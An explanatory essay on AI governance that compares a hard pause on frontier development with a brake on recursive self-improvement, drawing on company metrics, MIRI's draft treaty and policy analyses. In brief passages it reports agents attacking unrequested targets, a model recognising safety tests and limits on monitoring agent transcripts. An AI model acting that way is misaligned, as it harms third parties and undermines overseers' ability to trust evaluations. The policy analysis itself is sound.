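# A hard pause on frontier AI and a brake on recursive self-improvement: how they differ and which limits are feasible soon

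## How frontier models are built, and how AI now helps to build them

A hard pause on frontier AI and a brake on recursive self-improvement are two proposals for slowing AI development. Both apply to frontier models, the systems at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are among the few companies that build them. Under a hard pause, a company that had just finished one model could not start the large training run for the next. Under a brake, it could start the run but could not use its newest model to prepare for it. People, and older models if the rule allows them, would have to write the code and run the experiments.

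Support for one measure does not imply support for the other. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic adopted a small brake as an experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). But its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14 days are hopelessly inadequate and that developers need to stop. Readers need to know how a company makes a model, and which parts of that work AI already does, to understand what each side wants to restrict.

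### From a research idea to a released model

Building a frontier model starts with deciding what it should do better and which ideas deserve computing time. People still do most of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's coding agents (AI systems that write and run code over many steps) by type of research activity. Every type grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

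There is some evidence that AI judgement is improving here, but the evidence is narrow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test based on 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. Claude models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the human's choice was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026. But staff had chosen those moments because the human had gone wrong. On another 127 moments, where the human's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Spotting a colleague's wrong turn is useful, but it is a much narrower skill than choosing what a laboratory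 should work on.

Researchers then try the idea in small experiments, because a test on a small model costs far less than a mistake in a large one. AI is strongest at this step. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same exercise of making the code that trains a small model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it is not a real-world training speed-up. The results are mainly useful for comparing the models with each other and with a person.

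A second Anthropic experiment gave the Claude agents more freedom, letting them design every experiment themselves. They studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

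Ideas that survive go into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Agents write much of the surrounding code, increasingly monitor the runs, and fix faults. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, with little explanation. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. People still decide which improvements enter the main run and how large to make it. Summarising an outside study by the non-profit METR, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

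The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program. A scoring system rates each attempt, and training makes the better-rated behaviour more likely. Much of the preparation is work on code and data, so agents can do a good deal of it. OpenAI lists catching bugs among the steps that can hold up everything else, along with catching unsafe or misaligned behaviour during training. A misaligned model pursues something its developers did not intend. Humans still decide whether to scale up or pause.

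Testing begins during training and continues after it. The developer, sometimes with outside assessors, checks what the model can do and how it behaves. AI can write tests and grade answers (Claude was the judge in the detour study above), but people have to decide whether the evidence is good enough. That decision has become harder. According to Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, safety testers found that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When a model can tell this, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

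The company's own staff usually get the model before the public does. This is internal deployment, and it matters more for a brake than any other step, because it is where a finished model starts work on its successor. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, write that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. The scale is considerable. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

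Release to customers is the last step, and people decide on it. Delaying a release keeps the model from the public, but it does not by itself slow work on the next model if the company's researchers already have the unreleased one.

### Recursive self-improvement, in three stages

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, explains the word "recursive" with a family tree in the Harvard Gazette article *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* To list your ancestors, you ask who your parents are, then ask the same about each of them. In RSI, each model is like a parent that helps to produce a better child.

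The companies use the term RSI for two things. In its June paper, Anthropic uses it only for a system that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own, and says that nobody has built one yet. Three months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that RSI "is starting to happen" across the industry. Both statements can be true, because the first is about full RSI and the second is about the loop that may lead to it.

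The loop has roughly three stages. In the first, AI assists a researcher, who still does the job but asks a chatbot for a few lines of code or gives an agent a closely directed task. In the second, AI does most of the work under supervision. A person sets the goal and checks the results, while agents find the method, write the code and run the experiment. In the third, full RSI, no person needs to set the goal. The model identifies the current generation's flaws, decides what to try, and trains and deploys the successor.

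A company can move from the first stage to the second gradually, one task at a time, and different parts of its research can be at different stages at the same time. This makes a brake hard to draft, because the loop has no single start date.

No one knows whether the third stage is close, either. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028 it is more likely than not that someone could tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and it would do so autonomously. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Zittrain distrusts anyone with a firm timetable. He says some people see current systems as matching old patterns and badly suited to the conceptual leaps that improvement would require, while others think the systems have enough human ideas to recombine. Anthropic says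 progress could stall for lack of research judgement, chips or electricity, but considers this unlikely.

### What the companies say AI already does

The most quoted figure comes from Anthropic, which says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have also spoken of 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic regards the lower number as conservative because its attribution has gaps and other automatic tools, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines.

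Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, agrees that eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. He still calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him.

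In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index for research as a whole. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the two levels that matter most at present: at AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. In terms of the three stages, about a quarter of the work had reached the second, most of the rest was late in the first, and none had reached the third.

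To produce these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude assigned the automation levels. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having Claude both supply the evidence and judge its own work, as well as the lack of a standard method across companies, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

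OpenAI instead measures how long its agents run, not what they achieve. In mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time. OpenAI also says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means an AI that can complete a clearly specified piece of research while people direct it, even when the same job would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. Such a system is useful but not close to running the laboratory. The same publication reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

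The two companies' figures are not interchangeable, and all of them are self-reported. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described public evidence on the subject as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Outside access has improved since then, but only partly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

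Better measurement would not settle another objection, that progress may depend on the tasks humans still do, above all choosing problems. If so, a high percentage of the work done by AI means little. Anthropic answers that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. That seems right but incomplete. The company also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as Claude produces more code, which limits how much faster coding can speed up development as a whole.

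### Why anyone wants a limit

The worry is that testing, alignment and security work will fall behind. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) raise two open questions in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*: whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and whether human oversight can keep pace with faster research. Amodei argues in his September essay that it is time to slow down so that risk prevention can catch up. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. He wrote the essay after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

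With RSI, a model that has a rare fault may pass it on to the successor it helps to build, and the fault may become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation. Anthropic itself raises this possibility. People already review few of the company's agent transcripts. Its monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 reach a person. In one sample week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI R&D. That share understates the effort, because safety research often needs less computing power than training does.

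This evidence does not prove that a limit would help. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research, so a badly drawn rule might hold back the work it was meant to protect. But OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and cannot assume safety will keep pace.

Neither a hard pause nor a brake would switch off the models that people already use. Rodriguez points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if capabilities froze at their June 2026 level, and cites the ten thousand or more serious software vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found within weeks. A hard pause would allow such work to continue with existing models. Under a brake, a company could also release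 its newest model to customers, as long as it kept that model out of its own research on the next one.

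## What a hard pause would stop, and how it would end

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed plan for a hard pause, a draft treaty with notes explaining their choices, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want to keep anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would join. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty did not exist when they wrote it.

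### The limits on training

The treaty limits how much computing can go into training a model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use computing as a stand-in.

| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report and no approval |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
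| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

In the middle band, a developer would have to submit its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate how much computing the training run needs. Inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors could refuse. If the model showed worrying abilities during training, the treaty's technical body could order a pause.

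The upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by the middle of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. So the treaty would stop anyone from repeating many training runs that companies have already finished, as well as from training larger models. Scher and colleagues want the limit this low because training methods keep improving. By the time a treaty came into force, a model trained at the limit could be much more capable than one trained at the same scale in 2025.

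A treaty could not realistically stop people from using existing models, because companies have released many of them as files that anyone can download. But it could stop people from making large changes to those models, which is the purpose of the separate 10²³ limit. A company could still adapt its current model to a new task, but it could not keep making the model more capable through longer and longer reinforcement learning.

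The lowest threshold fits a separate hardware rule, under which anyone who owns more than 16 H100s (a type of Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a small private cluster could therefore cross the monitored threshold without permission, but reaching the prohibited one would be impractical.

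The technical body could still authorise training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director judges safe. The United States and China could each veto such an exception.

### Why the treaty restricts research too

A limit on computing would not stay effective for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in about four years a training run of 10²² FLOP would produce a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. Sixteen chips could then train in a week a model that would now take them two years. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually for ordinary consumer computers.

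Progress can also come in jumps, with less warning. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. A very different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studies a treaty that would only cap computing and says it would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models.

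MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well. It covers work on training methods that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train, methods for spreading training across many unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A research division would sort this research into work that countries must monitor and work they must ban. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. They could continue research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis or climate modelling, as long as it did not advance general abilities.

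These rules include a brake on RSI, since they would restrict an AI agent's research into better ways to train general-purpose models. The treaty goes further than a brake because it would also stop a person from inventing a better training method and the company from using it in a larger model, both of which a brake would allow.

A hard pause that includes a brake also takes on the brake's difficulties. Scher and colleagues point out that it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing model is doing forbidden research. In August 2025 they could treat the harder problem as less urgent, because it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. That assumption has held up poorly. A year later, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI R&D. Scher and colleagues had warned that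 once AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. A hard pause adopted now would probably need those more invasive controls on use from the first day.

### Six months, until it is safe, or for ever

The best-known call for a pause asked for much less than a hard pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter asked for a pause only in training, so researchers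 could have spent the six months developing better methods to use afterwards.

The laboratories did not stop. Neither Amodei nor Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signed the letter, because it was still comparatively early days, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Amodei now says that the models of that time could not act as agents in any coherent way or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. The AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, also critics of the companies, objected that the letter ignored existing misuse of AI and concentrated on hypothetical threats.

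Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind did sign a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They accepted that the danger was serious without accepting a pause. Musk had signed the pause letter, yet he now competes at the frontier with his own company, xAI. Scher and colleagues report that he has indicated he does so because he believes the race would happen even without him.

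Amodei's point about timing has some force, because a six-month pause in 2023 would have ended long before models had the abilities that worry him now. Any fixed-term pause has this weakness, since it ends whether or not anyone has learned how to make AI safer. Finke rates fixed terms highly for ease of checking and for precedent in other treaties, but poorly for tracking the danger. He adds that companies expecting the pause to lapse could spend the final months preparing to speed up again.

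The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls instead for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Bengio and Wozniak signed again, this time with Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI. In the institute's own polling, which a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

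Taken literally, the Statement asks for less than a hard pause. It would prohibit superintelligence but leave companies free to build better models that fall short of it. However, nobody can say which training run would produce superintelligence. In a version of their paper for a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues present their treaty as an example of how the Statement's prohibition could work in practice. The treaty would prohibit everything that materially advances towards superintelligence, because banning only the last step might come too late. A ban on superintelligence may therefore become a hard pause once someone drafts the rules.

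Their treaty would also end when a condition is met rather than on a set date, although they leave the details open. They suggest that governments might wait for an alignment research field with a years-long record of solving its problems, and for an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. They also mention strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI, and a single, internationally monitored development project. World leaders could add requirements about unemployment or the concentration of power. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

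Someone has to judge whether each of these conditions has been met, which is hard even for a narrow question. Finke describes a test in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. No tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers then opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had made the first test its exit condition, the pause might have ended even though people could still make the system produce harmful output.

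A council of experts could judge the evidence as a whole, but governments might not accept its verdict. Finke notes that a government could worry more about unemployment than the council did, or less about AI escaping human control. Past treaties offer little help. He surveyed agreements on warships, nuclear and biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and none named criteria for ending the treaty because it had achieved its purpose. They mainly set out how a country could leave early.

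Finke recommends limits that last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing them. Those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the member countries could not agree on the proposal, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has completed a major expansion of a frontier data centre. The notice period should leave members time to respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up.

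The most important difference between the two designs is probably what happens when governments disagree. Under Finke's plan, the pause ends unless its members agree to continue it. Under MIRI's, the limits stay unless both the United States and China accept a change. A government that fears a permanent halt would prefer Finke's rule, while one that fears an early restart would prefer MIRI's.

Some people would never let development resume above a certain level of capability. Finke attributes this position to Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Even a treaty with no exit clause would not be strictly permanent, because international law allows the parties to end a treaty if they all agree.

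In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes a pause whose end would depend on diplomacy. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would pause AI R&D as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate an international deal, possibly MIRI's. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid falling behind. The pause could therefore begin before there was an agreement, and could end whether or not AI had become safe.

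### Stopping without having to judge each practice

Supporters of a hard pause can say that it spares governments from having to decide which uses of AI in research are dangerous and which are routine. A brake requires someone to make that very difficult judgement, whereas a hard pause stops everything that makes frontier models more capable.

For training runs, this is largely true. An inspector can count operations without knowing what the developer intended or how the finished model will behave. MIRI's draft treaty also shifts the burden of proof by treating anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence.

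The advantage is smaller for research, because officials would still have to decide whether a new method would significantly improve general-purpose models. A technique invented for a medical model might work just as well in a general one. Officials would have to make similar decisions about the list of approved techniques and the exceptions for safe activities. Judging whether a method improves general models is easier than judging whether it is dangerous, but officials would still need expertise and would sometimes be wrong.

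Uncertainty about where the danger begins is a better reason to stop. Häggström compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. In his view, slowing to 50 km/h does not avert the danger, and the driver has to stop. The comparison assumes that slowing down does not help the driver see the edge, but Amodei thinks a slower pace would help developers see the dangers of AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

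Amodei's reply to the car analogy is fair, but it supports slowing down over stopping only if safety researchers need stronger models to make progress, or if a complete stop is impossible for other reasons. During a hard pause, researchers could still study today's models, though they would lose the chance to study the next ones.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development. He does not believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Scher and colleagues add that if a pause is delayed, AI chips will spread to more places and become harder to track, and that once a dangerous model exists, stopping new training is no longer enough.

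### Whether a pause is possible, and whether it is worth the cost

Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He does not explain what finding would change his mind, so it is hard to know how far to rely on that promise.

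His first reason is a strong argument against one country pausing alone. Roussel and colleagues quote a similar warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence, it pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Scher and colleagues do not dispute this. They estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause. Even a pause by both countries might gain only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

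But their treaty would bind China too, and Amodei does not say whether he would want a pause that bound everyone. If he would, his worry about authoritarian states is about whether governments could negotiate and enforce the treaty. If he would not, his objection has to rest on the benefits of AI and his confidence in safe development, without relying on China. The phrase "both infeasible and undesirable" does not separate these two very different disagreements.

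Anthropic has been more open to the idea. In June 2026, the company wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Internet Governance Project (2026), from a research group that has worked on digital governance for two decades, quotes that passage to argue against it. The group doubts that RSI will lead to an all-powerful system, and argues that a global pause cannot work even if the danger is real.

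On its account, an effective moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply. The United States, China, Russia, India and others would not trust each other enough to stop, and would not want foreign inspectors looking at their best technology. Each would have a strong incentive to cheat, because leadership in AI promises military and commercial advantages. Even if inspectors caught a large country cheating, the others could not force it to comply. A pause that worked would involve systematic surveillance of computing worldwide.

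The objection about surveillance is accurate, because MIRI's plan relies on inspecting data centres, tracking chips and monitoring researchers who used to work on restricted topics. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but they think uncontrolled development would concentrate power even more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. The claim that every government must take part from the start is less convincing. Scher and colleagues would begin with the two leading countries and use access to chips, security benefits and, where necessary, sanctions to bring in the rest, though this might fail.

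Whether the leading countries would cheat depends on what they think they could lose. Roussel and colleagues model this as a choice between racing and pausing, made by two states, one ahead and one behind. They give a safe victory a value of 1 and allow the harm from losing control of superintelligence to be much larger. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers.

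A simpler calculation than theirs shows why that cost matters. Suppose a state that races is certain to win but runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, and that it neither gains nor loses if both sides pause. If victory without catastrophe is worth 1, racing is worth 0.85 minus 0.15 times the cost of a catastrophe, which is negative once a catastrophe is about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. A government will therefore race if it sees losing control as a setback, but not if it sees it as the end of the country.

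In the full model, both states pause out of self-interest if the cost is high enough, and both race if it is low. In one range, each side prefers a mutual pause but will race if it fears the other is racing. In another, the leader pauses while the state behind sees a chance to overtake. The two are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, which is discouraging because Finke puts the American lead over China at only about seven months.

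Roussel and colleagues show that cheating is not inevitable, but they do not show that governments would cooperate today. They acknowledge that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited, but argue that it is growing, citing expert warnings and opinion polls. However, public concern does not mean that a government is ready to give up an advantage. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition.

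Even if every country complied, a pause would delay the benefits of AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI among the drawbacks of their plan, along with harm to industry and financial markets and the end of the American lead.

The loss would be smaller than under a ban on AI, since doctors and scientists could still use today's models and build specialised ones. But they would lose whatever a more capable general model could have added, and nobody knows how much that is. If Amodei's forecast is right, a six-month pause would delay the cures a little, while one lasting decades could withhold them from most people who are ill now. Scher and colleagues would accept that loss because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction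 intolerable. Amodei believes careful development can make the risks very small, and the loss is much harder to justify for anyone who shares that belief.

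## Which uses of AI in AI research a brake would cover

A brake on RSI would avoid much of that loss, because companies could keep training more capable models. However, its drafters would have to define which uses of AI in research it limits. Almost every step of AI research now involves AI, and a rule against all such uses would require researchers to write their code by hand again.

Some people use the term RSI for any case in which a model's abilities help make better models, as METR (2026) pointed out in July, so the term alone doesn't establish which uses a brake would cover. By that definition, RSI has been happening for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that researchers have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

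The word "self-improvement" can mislead too. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, separates "easy" RSI, in which AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI, from "hard" RSI, in which a system rewrites itself but keeps its memories and goals. AI companies are working towards the easy kind. A rule against systems that modify themselves would not cover it, because the model doing the research builds a different model.

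### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in his own name, proposed a clearer division on his blog, Hyperdimensional, in November 2026. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, metalsmiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology autonomously plans and develops its successor. Ball writes that, as far as anyone knows, this has never happened.

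Ball, Yoshua Bengio and Amodei disagree about a great deal, but none of them wants a company to hand its research over to AI. Ball supports laws worldwide against strong recursion and wants people to keep control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". In September, Bengio called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement (RSI), according to BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement*. Amodei calls full RSI "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", in a passage quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

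The dispute is about weak recursion, which Ball thinks governments should not ban. He expects it to make models more dangerous, perhaps quickly, but says the benefits come from the same abilities. A model that is better at designing chemicals could help someone make a weapon or a new material. Companies also depend on AI to monitor their agents, secure their systems and study how models work. Ball would address the risks with outside evaluators working inside the companies, published incident reports, strong security and audits. His employer would bear some of the cost of a stricter rule, though he says he speaks only for himself.

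Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion but almost none of strong recursion. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but Ball suspects that human researchers often specified those tasks, following aims that managers had chosen. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues also find that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors (*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, RAND, 2026).

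Weak recursion can gradually become strong recursion, which is a difficulty for Ball's position. Anthony Aguirre told CityNews that Anthropic's own charts show AI doing more and more of the research and getting closer to full autonomy. CSET's report does not separate AI that helps researchers from AI that replaces them, because real projects mix the two.

A law can limit something that changes gradually. Speed limits work because the police can measure speed, but human control over research is much harder to measure. Suppose AI writes five research plans each week, runs the experiments behind them and summarises the results, and a manager chooses one plan. The manager still makes the decision but has little practical control over the research. To enforce a ban on strong recursion alone, a government would have to check how well people understand the work and whether they can change its course.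 It would have to start checking while the recursion was still weak, so Ball's distinction is a good guide to what governments should prohibit but not to when they should start to act.

### Clear and disputed activities

Whether a rule covers an activity depends on whether it targets only strong recursion or tries to slow weak recursion as well.

| Activity | Ban on strong recursion | Brake that also slows weak recursion |
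|---|---|---|
| Completing code for an engineer | Clearly outside | Inside if the newest model does it, though the effect is small |
| Running experiments | Outside while people set the question and judge the results | Clearly inside |
| Choosing research directions | Clearly inside if no person decides | Clearly inside |
| Generating training data | Disputed if people do not check the data | Inside if the data go into a more capable model |
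| Grading other models | Disputed if the grades shape training | Disputed, depending on what the grades are for |
| Designing chips | Outside while people direct the work | Disputed |
| Alignment research that also raises capability | Outside while people direct it | Disputed |

CSET roughly divides the work between research engineers and research scientists. Engineers write code, watch experiments for crashes and fix bugs. Scientists form hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. A rule could let AI do the engineering and reserve the scientific decisions for people.

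Automated experiments do not fit neatly into that division. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a system called A-Evolve-Training, whose task was to improve a language model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Over four rounds, it tested training techniques and used the results to plan the next experiments. The model improved modestly. This is weak recursion in Ball's terms because people chose the goal, but the system made some of the decisions a scientist would make.

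An AI model can help build its successor by generating training data. At CSET's workshop, an employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have built alone. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, describe a loop in which a model generates data, trains on it, becomes better at generating data and repeats the process. They are very unsure whether this would lead to rapid improvement. But if it did, a brake that covered only AI agents doing research would miss it, because the loop doesn't need such agents.

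When AI is used for grading, what matters most is how the score is used. Companies already use models as judges on a massive scale, to filter training data and to mark solutions. When a judge scores attempts during reinforcement learning, its scores determine what the new model learns, whereas a judge that only tests a finished model doesn't change it. In his Harvard Gazette interview, Zittrain suggests that people might go further and ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better". A model that does this is choosing the research direction.

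Chip design is disputed for a different reason. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that a system cannot recursively self-improve unless it can also improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. If he is right, a brake that excludes chip design would miss an essential part of the loop. But a better chip doesn't help until a factory mass-produces it, so this part of the loop is slow and hard to hide. Covering chip design would also extend the rule to chip companies that don't train frontier models. So a first version of a brake could reasonably leave it out.

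### Research that serves both safety and capability

Most proposals for a brake make some allowance for safety research, and Anthropic exempts such research from its 14-day wait. Ball points out that interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) and alignment research can improve capabilities too. A developer that learns why a model ignores instructions can use that knowledge to make models safer, but also to make them do longer jobs without help.

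One example is the experiment in which Claude agents studied how a weak model can supervise a strong one. The question matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. But a method that gets strong performance out of weak supervision could also help a company train a better model from worse feedback. This project probably gave Anthropic little direct advantage, since the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, but a more successful project could have given it a large one.

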